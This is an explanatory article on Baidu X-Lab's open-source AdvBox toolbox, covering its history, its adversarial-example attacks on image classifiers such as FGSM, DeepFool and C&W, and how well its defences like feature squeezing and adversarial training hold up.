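# AdvBox, Baidu X-Lab's toolkit for adversarial examples

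## What is AdvBox, and who made it?

AdvBox is an open-source Python toolbox for making adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. X-Lab, a security laboratory at the Chinese search company Baidu, published the code on GitHub in August 2018 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Most of the toolbox deals with image classifiers, neural networks that give a picture a label such as "tiger cat". The user supplies a trained model and a picture and picks an attack. A successful attack produces a second picture that looks much like the first to a person but gets a different label from the model. AdvBox also has some defences, and Baidu later added related tools and demonstrations, including a T-shirt meant to hide its wearer from a smart camera.

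Baidu X-Lab wrote the toolbox to spare security engineers the work of coding known attacks from scratch, according to the project's front page as of December 2018 (Baidu, *AdvBox*, 2018). With ready-made attacks, engineers could build collections of adversarial examples to study, try out new AI applications and harden the models a business relied on. The laboratory thought errors caused by adversarial examples would do most harm in driverless cars and face recognition.

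The page also stressed the choice of frameworks, the software libraries engineers use to build and run neural networks. A model written for one framework does not normally run in another. AdvBox supported Baidu's own PaddlePaddle as well as PyTorch, Caffe2, MxNet, Keras and TensorFlow, so engineers could keep using the one they knew.

### The definition of an adversarial example

Adversarial examples were known before AdvBox. In the manual page for the attack code, *Adversarialbox*, X-Lab credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering them in image classification. The researchers found that changes almost invisible to a person could mislead the best networks of the time. To find such changes, they kept the network fixed and searched for the change to the image that maximised the prediction error.

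X-Lab's white paper on AdvBox, from January 2020, puts the idea formally. Let F be the model, O the original input and F(O) the label the model gives it. Then ADV is an adversarial example if

F(ADV) ≠ F(O) and D(ADV, O) < ε

where D measures the distance between the two inputs and ε (epsilon) is a threshold. The first condition requires the label to change. The second keeps the alteration small, and without it the definition would be empty, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a lorry.

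In this definition, F(O) is the label the model gives the original, which may be wrong. If it is wrong, an altered copy that gets the correct label meets both conditions, so experimenters usually start from pictures the model labels correctly. The threshold ε stands in for "looks the same to a person", and whoever runs the attack chooses it.

D determines how strict a given ε is. The perturbation is the change added to the original, ADV − O, and AdvBox's attacks measure it with one of three norms. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. The L2 norm, or Euclidean size, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel.

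For example, a grey picture might have four pixels with brightness values of (100, 150, 200, 50), on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. If an altered copy has the values (103, 150, 196, 50), the perturbation is (3, 0, −4, 0). Two pixels differ, so L0 is 2. L2 is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and L∞ is 4. The table compares this change with two others to the same picture.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
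|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (0, 10, 0, 0) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The single pixel changed by 10 is the smallest perturbation under L0 but the largest under L2 and L∞. The reverse is true of the faint shift of all four pixels. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that an attack needs only a "small" perturbation unless they know the norm.

A picture's size and brightness scale also affect these measurements. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the format in Baidu's Keras example, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Changing every number by 2 gives an L∞ of 2 but an L2 of about 776. If a framework stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, L2 and L∞ shrink by a factor of 255, while L0 stays the same.

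### What the attacker knows and wants

The definition doesn't limit how the attacker finds ADV. *Model security*, part of the manual for MindArmour, a comparable toolbox from Huawei, divides attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's structure and parameters and can use them to compute gradients. These show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output, and so which way to change each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to learn by submitting altered pictures and checking the results.

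In 2018, Baidu listed eight white-box attacks and two black-box attacks in AdvBox. But an outsider attacking a commercial service usually has only black-box access, because the service returns labels and keeps its parameters private. In the white paper, X-Lab presented attacks on such services as an advance over earlier toolboxes, and VentureBeat quoted that claim in its news report, *Baidu details its adversarial toolbox for testing robustness of AI models*.

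Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so that F(ADV) ≠ F(O). In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong label t in advance and succeeds only if F(ADV) = t. This is harder because, with a 1,000-label classifier, only one of the 999 wrong labels counts as success.

A worked example for PaddlePaddle shows a targeted attack on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The network labels a photograph of a cat "tiger cat" with a score of 0.38. After the attack, it labels the altered photograph "football helmet", the attack's target, with a score of 0.90.

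### X-Lab and the authors

X-Lab was a research group within Baidu's security business. Its head was Tao (Lenx) Wei, a former associate professor at Peking University, according to *Liu Yan (Dou Goodman)*, a speaker biography on InfoconDB, a database of security-conference talks. According to the same biography, "Dou Goodman", the first name on the white paper, is Liu Yan, who led X-Lab's AI security team, wrote an "AI Safety Trilogy" of technical books and started AdvBox as an open-source project.

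Wang Yang, a senior security researcher with an interest in face recognition, maintained and contributed to the project. Hao Xin came from security product development at Baidu and worked on object detection and image classification. Hao is the second author of the white paper, though the biography does not connect Hao with AdvBox. The remaining authors are Wu Yuesheng, Xiong Junfeng and Zhang Huan. All the Chinese names in the author list have the family name first.

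Most of AdvBox's code came through one account. Ecosyste.ms' *AdvBox*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, lists 351 commits (saved changes to the code), 300 of them from a user called "maidou". The next most active account made 16. Ecosyste.ms does not match accounts to people, and a commit can include a colleague's work, so these counts don't show which author wrote what. They do suggest that AdvBox was a small team's project and that its upkeep depended on very few people.

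In 2018 Baidu said the toolbox was widely used within the company, but did not name a product or give a figure, so it is harder to judge how much the rest of Baidu used it.

### From first release to white paper

Sources give three different dates for AdvBox's origin. The white paper's reference list dates the software to March 2018. GitHub's metadata, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, dates the repository's creation to 8 August 2018, and the repository's front page from December 2018 shows the same date for the licence file and the English introduction. X-Lab asked academics to cite the software as a work of March 2019 in Baidu's *Advbox Family* (2019), an early README (the introductory page of a repository) that survives in another user's copy.

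August 2018 is the only one of the three release dates supported by public code. March 2019 cannot be the first release, because version 0.4 was on GitHub the previous December. It may be when somebody drafted the citation. March 2018 is harder to explain. X-Lab could have had a private version five months before it published the code, or the white paper's date could be a typo for March 2019. The matching month makes a typo plausible, but there is no proof. VentureBeat's remark that the first release came "over a year" before the paper fits either date in 2018.

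Version numbers don't help much in establishing the rest of the sequence. Developers normally use tags to mark the state of the code that belongs to each version, but Ecosyste.ms found none in the repository, so anyone who wants version 0.3 has to look for it among the commits.

The README for version 0.3, Baidu's *AdvBox*, nevertheless survives in another user's copy. It lists PaddlePaddle, Caffe2, Keras and TensorFlow as supported frameworks, and the same ten attacks and five defences as version 0.4. Version 0.4 added support for PyTorch and MxNet, tutorials in Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code), and support for GraphPipe, a system for querying a model over a network whatever framework produced it. A new command-line tool could use GraphPipe to run a black-box attack without the user writing any code.

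According to the file dates on the December 2018 page, X-Lab added the command-line tool on 19 October and most of the notebooks on 27 November, then prepared the code for pip, Python's standard installer, on 5 December. Version 0.4.1 is on the Python Package Index as Baidu's *AdvBox*. The listing has no upload date, but early December 2018 or soon after would fit. That package runs only on Python 2, the older version of the language. Support for Python 3 came later.

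The manual page that X-Lab revised after the white paper still lists the same ten attacks as version 0.3, with one more defence.

At some point the repository also moved on GitHub, from the company's "baidu" account to a separate organisation called "advboxes". Ecosyste.ms shows the old address leading to the new owner. The manual still gives the old address for downloads.

The white paper, *Advbox: a toolbox to generate adversarial examples that fool neural networks*, appeared on arXiv on 13 January 2020, seventeen months after the repository opened. AIhub (2020) listed it among the month's most tweeted papers, with the same six authors in the same order as the citation Baidu now requests in its README. That citation replaced one from March 2019 that credited only "Baidu X-lab". It still refers to the arXiv preprint, not a journal or conference version.

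### The Advbox Family

By the time of the white paper, AdvBox had grown from a single toolbox into a set of security tools. The README with the March 2019 citation is already titled "Advbox Family" and covers the original AdvBox, a detection tool and three application demonstrations. A later copy of Baidu's *Advbox Family* (2019), taken after 331 commits, also includes AdvSDK, AdvPoison and a tool called ODD. In the most recent version of Baidu's *Advbox Family*, the original toolbox has been renamed AdversarialBox. "AdvBox" can therefore mean the repository, the whole family or, in older documents, the attack code alone.

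AdversarialBox contains the attack code and the defences, and builds on the first version of Foolbox, a toolbox from the University of Tübingen. AdvSDK is a lightweight kit for generating adversarial examples in PaddlePaddle only. AdvDetect is meant to detect adversarial examples in large amounts of data, but its homepage was an empty file when the reviewer opened it, according to *AdvBox*, an undated review on Edwin Wenink's website.

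ODD, short for Object Detector Deception, attacks networks that both locate and name the objects in a picture. Users could plug in a model and write their own attack goal, but X-Lab supplied only one model, a variant of the YOLO detector. The README no longer lists ODD as a component, and the only remaining link to it is beside the title of a 2019 conference talk. VentureBeat described another component, Perceptron, which has no entry in the README. It tests how well a model performs under noise, blurring, rotation and similar changes.

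The application demonstrations use the same ideas on working systems. Face Recognition Attack contains code for fooling face-recognition models. Stealth T-shirt contains the programs for a smart camera and for shirts that prevent the camera from detecting their wearers. X-Lab showed the shirts at the hacker conference DEF CON. Fake Face Detect is a defensive tool that checks whether a face in a picture or video is forged. It consists of a script that sends the picture or video to a detection service on Baidu's servers, so the open code does not include the detector itself.

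AdvPoison differs from everything else in the collection because it deals with data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by adding doctored pictures or false labels, so that the model trained on it is faulty. The definition F(ADV) ≠ F(O) does not cover poisoning, because it assumes that the attacker changes only the input and leaves the model F as it is. In its entry for the component, Baidu writes only "Data poisoning". The reviewer on Wenink's website found one worked example in the folder, with versions for PaddlePaddle and PyTorch, which attacks a model for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

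## How does AdvBox produce an adversarial example?

AdvBox uses three classes to produce an adversarial example. A model class wraps the trained network, an attack class searches for a perturbation, and an adversary class stores the picture and the result.

### Model, attack and adversary

In X-Lab's Keras example, the user loads ResNet-50, wraps it in a model object, and creates an attack on that object using FGSM, the simplest of the attacks explained below. The user then passes the attack an adversary object containing the photograph. After the search, the same adversary object contains the altered copy.

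During the search, the attack needs only the network's scores for a picture and the gradient from the model object, and it uses them to build a candidate picture. According to the white paper, the adversary class stores the original picture, the target label if there is one, and the adversarial example, and it accepts a candidate if the network misclassifies it.

The model object also stores details of the network that an attack would otherwise have to handle. In the Keras example, these include the permitted brightness range, 0 to 255, and the position of the colour channels in the data. ResNet-50 takes inputs with the average colour of its training pictures, (104, 116, 123), subtracted. The model object does this subtraction, so the attack can work on ordinary pixel values.

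This division lets one attack run on several frameworks. PyTorch and TensorFlow 1, the version AdvBox used, compute gradients differently. PyTorch works backwards through the operations it has just carried out, while TensorFlow 1 adds the gradient calculation to a fixed plan of operations and then runs the plan. Both produce an array with one number for each number in the picture. The model class handles the framework and returns this array, so the attack code stays the same. X-Lab therefore needed only eight attacks and five wrappers, instead of 40 separate programs, to run eight white-box attacks on PaddlePaddle, PyTorch, MxNet, Keras and TensorFlow.

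The PaddlePaddle-only AdvSDK gives up this portability.

### The debt to Foolbox

AdvBox's design comes from Foolbox, which has five modules: models, criteria, distances, attacks and adversarials (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017). As in AdvBox, Foolbox's model module wraps a framework and supplies predictions and gradients, and its adversarial object keeps the original input with the result. AdvBox has no separate module for criteria or distances. Its adversary class determines what counts as success, and each attack has its own distance measure.

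Foolbox users have more choice than AdvBox users about what counts as an adversarial example. They can require, for instance, that the original label drop out of the model's top five predictions, or that the target label reach a given probability. The AdvBox white paper mentions only misclassification as a criterion.

The two projects' introductory examples are also similar. Foolbox's *Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks*, its page on the Python Package Index, wraps ResNet-50 in a class called KerasModel, with the same brightness range and average colour. These numbers are weak evidence on their own, because any correct example for this network would need them, but the shared class and argument names are better evidence.

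Baidu's later README describes AdversarialBox as "inspired and based on FoolBox v1". The last version of the white paper on arXiv also acknowledges this. The second and fourth versions don't, although the paper cites Foolbox as related work and includes it in a table comparing toolboxes.

### The six attacks in the white paper

The white paper names six attacks, all white-box: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. It does not explain the mathematics, which is in the original papers. In the formulas below, y is the label of the original picture O, and δ is the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer for label y gets worse, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels.

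**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

ADV = O + ε · sign(∇L(O, y))

The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. To a linear approximation, a small change δ raises the loss by δ · ∇L. If no pixel may change by more than ε, this product is largest when each pixel changes by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. FGSM is therefore the best single step under the L∞ norm, provided the loss is close to linear.

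**BIM**, the basic iterative method, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

ADVₖ₊₁ = clip(ADVₖ + α · sign(∇L(ADVₖ, y)))

BIM starts from the original image, ADV₀ = O. The clip function brings a pixel back within limits if it has moved more than ε from its original value or left the permitted brightness range. BIM also works with the L∞ norm. It needs one gradient calculation per step, but it can follow a curved loss, where FGSM's single long step may head in the wrong direction.

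**PGD**, projected gradient descent, normally uses BIM's update but starts from a random point within ε of the original. Different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples, so an attacker who fails once can try again. The names BIM and PGD overlap. Foolbox's documentation page *Gradient-based attacks* describes one of its iterative attacks as "Basic Iterative Method, Projected Gradient Descent or FGSM^k" and makes the random start optional. PGD also generates the altered pictures for adversarial training, one of AdvBox's defences.

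**DeepFool** looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. For a linear classifier with two labels, whose score f(O) = w · O is positive for one label and negative for the other, the answer is exact:

δ = −f(O) · w / ‖w‖₂²

The length of this perturbation is |f(O)| / ‖w‖₂, the ordinary distance from a point to a plane. A neural network isn't linear, so DeepFool approximates it with a linear classifier around the current picture, calculates the distance to the boundary with every other label, and moves towards the nearest boundary. It repeats this from the new position until the label changes. The usual version minimises L2, but Rauber and colleagues also supply an L∞ version.

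**JSMA**, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes as few pixels as possible and so serves the L0 norm. It is a targeted attack. With Zⱼ as the model's score for label j and t as the target, each pixel i gets a saliency score:

Sᵢ = (∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ|

A pixel's saliency, Sᵢ, is zero unless brightening the pixel would raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of the other classes. In the version Rauber and colleagues describe, the attack changes the pixel with the highest saliency, recalculates and repeats. Each altered pixel may change a lot.

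**Carlini-Wagner**, or C&W, treats the search as an optimisation problem. Its L2 version looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxⱼ≠ₜ Zⱼ(O + δ) − Zₜ(O + δ), −κ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the target label's score rises relative to the highest other score, and stops shrinking once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0, it stops shrinking as soon as the scores are level, while a larger κ produces a more confident misclassification. The constant c sets the weight given to reaching the target label relative to keeping δ small, and the attack usually tries several values. It requires many more gradient calculations than FGSM, which needs only one.

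The white paper calls JSMA a common baseline for L0, C&W for L2, and FGSM and PGD for L∞. It doesn't assign a norm to BIM or DeepFool.

The attacks also differ in how they treat the size of the perturbation, which affects any comparison of their results. *Adversarial Library*, a separate collection of attacks, classes DeepFool and C&W as "minimal" attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that works. It classes PGD as a "budget" attack, which tries to succeed within a limit, ε, that the user sets beforehand. Some of AdvBox's attacks don't fit neatly into either class because they tune their own settings to look for the smallest perturbation, a feature Foolbox also has.

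### A worked example

A classifier with only four pixels is small enough to attack by hand. Let its weights be w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4) and the original picture O = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The score is

0.30 − 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.08

A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", so the classifier labels the picture "cat".

To raise the loss for "cat", FGSM has to lower the score. It darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. With ε = 0.1, the altered picture is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6), which scores

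0.25 − 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.06

The label is now "dog". Every pixel has moved by 0.1, so L∞ is 0.1 and L2 is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2.

DeepFool uses the length of the weight vector, √0.54 ≈ 0.735, to calculate the distance to the boundary, 0.08 / 0.735 ≈ 0.109. The perturbation is about (−0.074, 0.044, −0.030, 0.059). The pixels with the largest weights change most because they affect the score most. The perturbed picture scores exactly 0, which is not yet "dog". Making the perturbation 2% larger is enough to cross the boundary, and raises its L2 norm only to about 0.111.

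DeepFool's perturbation is little more than half the size of FGSM's, mostly because FGSM was run with an ε of 0.1, which goes well past the boundary. An ε of 0.08 / 1.4 ≈ 0.057, where 1.4 is the sum of the weights' absolute values, would just reach it. The table compares the attacks on equal terms and adds a JSMA-style perturbation, which darkens only the pixel with the largest weight.

| Perturbation | Score afterwards | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
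|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | −0.06 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| FGSM, smallest ε that reaches the boundary | 0 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| DeepFool, before the extra 2% | 0 | 4 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| One pixel only | 0 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

Each of the three perturbations that stop at the decision boundary is the smallest of the three in the norm its attack is designed for. DeepFool's perturbation is now only about 5% smaller than FGSM's in L2.

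The other attacks add little here because the classifier is linear. The gradient points the same way everywhere, so BIM moves along FGSM's line in shorter steps. With α = 0.04, each step lowers the score by 0.056, and the second crosses the boundary at an L∞ of 0.08. C&W with κ = 0 would aim for the same boundary point as DeepFool. On a real network, the gradient changes with the input, so the extra calculations can help.

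A real picture also has far more pixels. Under FGSM, the small change to each pixel shifts the score in the same direction. Across 150,528 numbers, changes too faint for a person to notice can together alter the label.

### Which attacks the code contains

Baidu's front page from December 2018 has a longer list than the white paper, but PGD is not among its ten attacks.

| Attack | Access | Main norm | 2018 front page | White paper |
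|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | L∞ | Yes | Yes |
| BIM | White-box | L∞ | Yes | Yes |
| DeepFool | White-box | L2 | Yes | Yes |
| JSMA | White-box | L0 | Yes | Yes |
| C&W | White-box | L2 | Yes | Yes |
| PGD | White-box | L∞ | No | Yes |
| L-BFGS | White-box | L2 | Yes | No |
| ILCM | White-box | L∞ | Yes | No |
| MI-FGSM | White-box | L∞ | Yes | No |
| Single Pixel Attack | Black-box | L0 | Yes | No |
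| Local Search Attack | Black-box | L0 | Yes | No |

Szegedy and colleagues' method, L-BFGS, is named after a standard optimisation algorithm. It minimises L(O + δ, t) + λ‖δ‖₂², where t is the target label, while keeping every pixel in the permitted range. It then searches over λ to find the smallest perturbation that makes the model predict t. C&W has the same general form but a different penalty.

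ILCM and MI-FGSM are both variants of BIM. ILCM, the iterative least-likely class method, picks the label to which the model gives the lowest probability for the original picture, then changes the picture step by step towards that label. The intended result is a gross mistake, such as labelling a cat as a lorry, whereas an untargeted attack might only produce the wrong breed of cat. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients and the search is less likely to get stuck. As an example of normal settings, the version of MI-FGSM in Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, takes ten steps of 2/255 and caps the change to any pixel at 8/255, or eight levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

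PGD is missing from the 2018 list and from the AdversarialBox manual, which already cites the 2020 white paper. X-Lab may have added PGD after the 2018 list and left the manual out of date, or it may have counted PGD as a form of BIM, since the two are so similar.

Baidu's published examples confirm only some of the listed attacks. The notebooks run FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA, and the command-line tool's output shows it running a file called localsearch.py. The reviewer on Edwin Wenink's website found that it "requires some effort" to find all the homepage's attacks in the repository's code. The reviewer was criticising the organisation and documentation, and did not name any attack as missing.

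AdvBox's version of an attack may differ from the textbook version of the same name. In the Keras example, Baidu sets FGSM's ε to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, describes it as the step size, and sets the number of steps to 100. Textbook FGSM takes one step. These settings suggest that AdvBox's FGSM could repeat the step until the label changes, which would make it behave more like BIM. Anyone comparing AdvBox's FGSM results with another toolbox's would need to check this first.

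### Native support and GraphPipe

According to the 2018 front page, AdvBox natively supports all six of its frameworks. Native support means that AdvBox has a model class for the framework and can get gradients from it, so white-box attacks work. The published example notebooks cover FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA for PyTorch and TensorFlow, but only FGSM for MxNet.

It is less clear how AdvBox accesses Caffe2 models. The white paper lists Caffe2 among the platforms that AdvBox reaches through GraphPipe, but the README for version 0.3, which predates GraphPipe support, lists a white-box tutorial on a network in "caffe". AdvBox must have had some direct access to Caffe models by then, though it is unclear from the tutorial's title whether "caffe" means Caffe2 or the older Caffe.

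Native support also depends on the framework's version. The requirements file that Ecosyste.ms reproduces specifies TensorFlow 1.10.1 and Keras 2.2.2, both from 2018. TensorFlow 2 changed how programs run models and compute gradients, so code written for version 1.10 may not work with it.

AdvBox can also attack a model through GraphPipe, an open-source system from Oracle that runs a trained model as a service. AdvBox sends the service a picture and gets back scores but no gradients, so it can only make black-box attacks this way.

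Many frameworks can use this route because they can save models in ONNX, a common file format that GraphPipe can serve. Baidu names PaddlePaddle, PyTorch, Caffe2, MxNet, Microsoft's CNTK and the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and the white paper also lists MATLAB and Chainer. For CNTK, scikit-learn, MATLAB and Chainer, AdvBox therefore supports only black-box attacks. PyTorch users can choose between the native route, which provides gradients, and ONNX, which doesn't.

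### The black-box tool

To use the command-line tool, which Baidu advertises as "Zero-Coding", the user starts the GraphPipe service and gives the tool the service's address. The tool then runs local search, the only attack it offers.

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) introduced both of AdvBox's black-box attacks. As Rauber and colleagues describe it, the single-pixel attack sets one pixel to black or white, checks the label, and moves on to another pixel if the label hasn't changed. A 224 by 224 pixel picture could need about 100,000 queries, and there may be no single pixel that changes the label.

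Local search uses its queries more selectively. It makes an extreme change to individual pixels and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. The pixels that cause the largest falls are the most sensitive. The attack alters these pixels, looks for more sensitive pixels nearby, and repeats this until the label changes. The probabilities show where a change has the most effect, as gradients do in a white-box attack. Local search could not rank the pixels if a service returned only a label, with no score.

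By default, AdvBox's tool alters five pixels per round and searches up to five pixels away in each direction, a square of 11 by 11 pixels. It stops after 200 rounds if it hasn't succeeded.

Baidu's demonstration attacks SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, running as a local service. The default picture is a mug, which the network labels 504, "coffee mug" in ImageNet's standard numbering. In the round logged as number 4, the label changes to 463, "bucket". At five pixels a round, the attack had altered at most 25 pixels by then. The run took about 100 seconds. Baidu warns that the time depends on connection speed and strongly recommends running the service on the user's own computer.

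In the log, the winning label "bucket" has a score of only 0.00127. If that is a probability, it is barely above the 0.001 that each of 1,000 labels would get from guessing. The tool may have converted the scores into probabilities twice, which would make them nearly equal. If so, the real figures would be about 0.40 for "coffee mug" in the round before and 0.24 for "bucket" at the end. Either way, the attack succeeded by AdvBox's test, which checks only the label.

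The demonstration covers one picture and one small network, so it shows that the tool can work but not how often it does. A failed run would not have proved SqueezeNet safe either. Rauber and colleagues point out that practical attacks take shortcuts and can miss an adversarial example that exists, so they advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found. AdvBox's white-box attacks allow this for models with native support, but the command-line tool has only local search.

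## Which defences and robustness tests did it include, and do they work?

AdvBox has code for six defences. Feature squeezing, spatial smoothing and thermometer encoding alter the picture before the network processes it, while label smoothing, Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training alter how the network learns. X-Lab's white paper lists all six but reports no tests of them. Based on other researchers' evidence, adversarial training is the strongest of the six, though it still leaves many pictures open to attack.

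Thermometer encoding seems to have been added late. Baidu's front page from December 2018 lists only the other five defences, while another copy of the version 0.4 README lists all six.

### Squeezing and smoothing the picture

A picture usually contains more detail than a classifier needs. Weilin Xu and colleagues, who introduced feature squeezing in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), argued that the spare detail gives attackers room to work in. One way to remove it is to reduce the bit depth, the number of binary digits that store each colour value. With b bits and a brightness x between 0 and 1, the squeezed value is

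x′ = round((2ᵇ − 1) · x) / (2ᵇ − 1)

An ordinary picture stores each value in 8 bits, which allow 256 levels. Reducing this to 3 bits leaves eight levels, about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. The grey picture (100, 150, 200, 50) then becomes (109, 146, 182, 36). The altered copy (103, 150, 196, 50) becomes the same picture, so the reduction removes the perturbation.

Rounding can also make a perturbation larger. A pixel value of 200 rounds down to 182 and 201 rounds up to 219, so a change of 1 becomes a change of more than 36.

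Baidu's Keras example sets the bit depth to 8. Whole-number pixel values already fit into 8 bits, so this setting doesn't change an ordinary picture. Anyone who copies the example for protection has to choose a lower bit depth.

Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. Suppose an attack turns one pixel white in a grey patch, so that a 3 by 3 square has the values 118, 120, 121, 119, 255, 122, 120, 117 and 121. The median is 120, which replaces the 255. This makes smoothing suited to countering attacks that change a few pixels a lot, such as JSMA. It doesn't remove a faint shift of the whole patch, since adding 2 to every pixel also adds 2 to the median.

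Xu and colleagues also used squeezing to detect adversarial examples. Their detector runs the classifier on the input picture and on a squeezed copy, and rejects the picture if the two sets of scores differ by more than a threshold. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with ten labels.

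The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that feature squeezing also detected examples made with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and JSMA, but only when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Xu and colleagues limited their claims to such "static" examples and said that squeezing alone was not a reliable defence. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger versions of existing attacks easily got past the detector with little visible distortion.

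AdvBox includes all five of the attacks that feature squeezing detected. A user who makes adversarial examples against an undefended model and then turns squeezing on is therefore running a test that squeezing is known to do well on. The result is weak evidence of how well squeezing works against an attacker who expects it.

### Thermometer encoding and obfuscated gradients

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones. With five equal ranges between 0 and 1, a brightness of 0.5 falls in the third range and becomes 00111, while 0.7 falls in the fourth and becomes 01111. A small perturbation usually leaves a pixel in the same range, so the network receives the same input as before. The network has to be trained on encoded images, so a user can't simply add the encoding to a finished model.

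The encoding also makes gradients useless to an ordinary white-box attack. As a pixel gets brighter, its code stays the same within each brightness range and jumps at the boundary to the next, so the gradient is zero within ranges and undefined at the boundaries.

Jacob Buckman and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. They combined it with adversarial training and reported 79% accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, up from a previous best of about 50%.

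That entire gain disappeared within months. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven of them, including thermometer encoding, seemed strong because of obfuscated gradients, which means they denied attacks useful gradients but left the adversarial examples in place. Attacks designed to get around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

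When attacks could change each pixel by up to about 8 levels out of 255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% with thermometer encoding alone. It was 30% with both the encoding and adversarial training, and 47% with adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding appears to have weakened the defence.

X-Lab's white paper appeared about two years after these results and lists thermometer encoding without warning that it had been broken. Including it in a research toolbox is reasonable, because researchers need broken defences for comparison. But an engineer looking for protection could easily take the list as a recommendation.

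Bit-depth reduction is also a step function and can hide gradients in the same way. A failed gradient attack on a model that uses it is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Smoothed labels and added noise

Label smoothing changes the answers the network learns from. In ordinary training with ten labels, a picture of a cat has a target of 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. A smoothed version might use 0.9 for "cat" and about 0.011 for each of the other nine. This discourages extreme confidence and is also meant to shrink the gradients an attacker relies on. Shrinking them all doesn't affect FGSM, which uses only the sign of each number in the gradient. To help against FGSM, label smoothing would have to move the boundary between labels further from the pictures.

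The white paper credits label smoothing to Xu and colleagues' feature-squeezing paper. That looks like a mistake, because they evaluated bit-depth reduction and spatial smoothing, and label smoothing is an older training technique.

Gaussian augmentation adds copies of the training pictures with random noise drawn from a bell curve, and keeps the original labels. The network learns to ignore small random changes. The user doesn't need to know which attack to expect, and generating the noise takes almost no computation. Its weakness is that an attacker's perturbation isn't random.

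In the four-pixel worked example, FGSM moved every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction and changed the label from "cat" to "dog". If a coin toss chose each pixel's direction instead, only two of the 16 equally likely patterns would produce "dog", and one more would land exactly on the boundary.

The gap between random and worst-case perturbations widens with more pixels, because random changes mostly cancel each other out. If a linear classifier has n weights of equal size, the worst-case perturbation moves the score √n times as far as a typical random one with the same L∞ norm. A 224 by 224 colour picture contains 150,528 numbers, so the factor is about 388. Real networks aren't linear, so the exact factor will differ, but a classifier can withstand heavy random noise and still fail against a much fainter perturbation that an attacker has chosen.

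### Adversarial training

Adversarial training deals with the worst case directly, by attacking the network while it learns. With θ for the network's parameters and E for the average over the training pictures, the objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, O + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. For the four-pixel classifier, the inner part has an exact solution, which lowers the score by 1.4ε. On a real network nobody can calculate the maximum exactly, so Aleksander Madry and colleagues, whose 2017 paper X-Lab cites for this defence, approximated it with PGD. If PGD misses the worst perturbation, the network trains on a weaker one.

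With ten PGD steps for each batch of pictures, the method needs about eleven gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Madry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network labelled 87% of these correctly after adversarial training, compared with 95% after ordinary training. Under PGD attack, the adversarially trained network labelled 46% correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured almost the same figure, 47%, which is good evidence that the defence didn't depend on hidden gradients.

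Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, also found that adversarial training was among the most effective defences, and that it helped against kinds of attack other than the one used in training. Because the ranking of two models could change with the attack settings, they recommended plotting a model's accuracy across a range of settings instead of relying on a single figure. They noted that AdvBox and similar toolboxes lacked some of the attacks they needed for the study.

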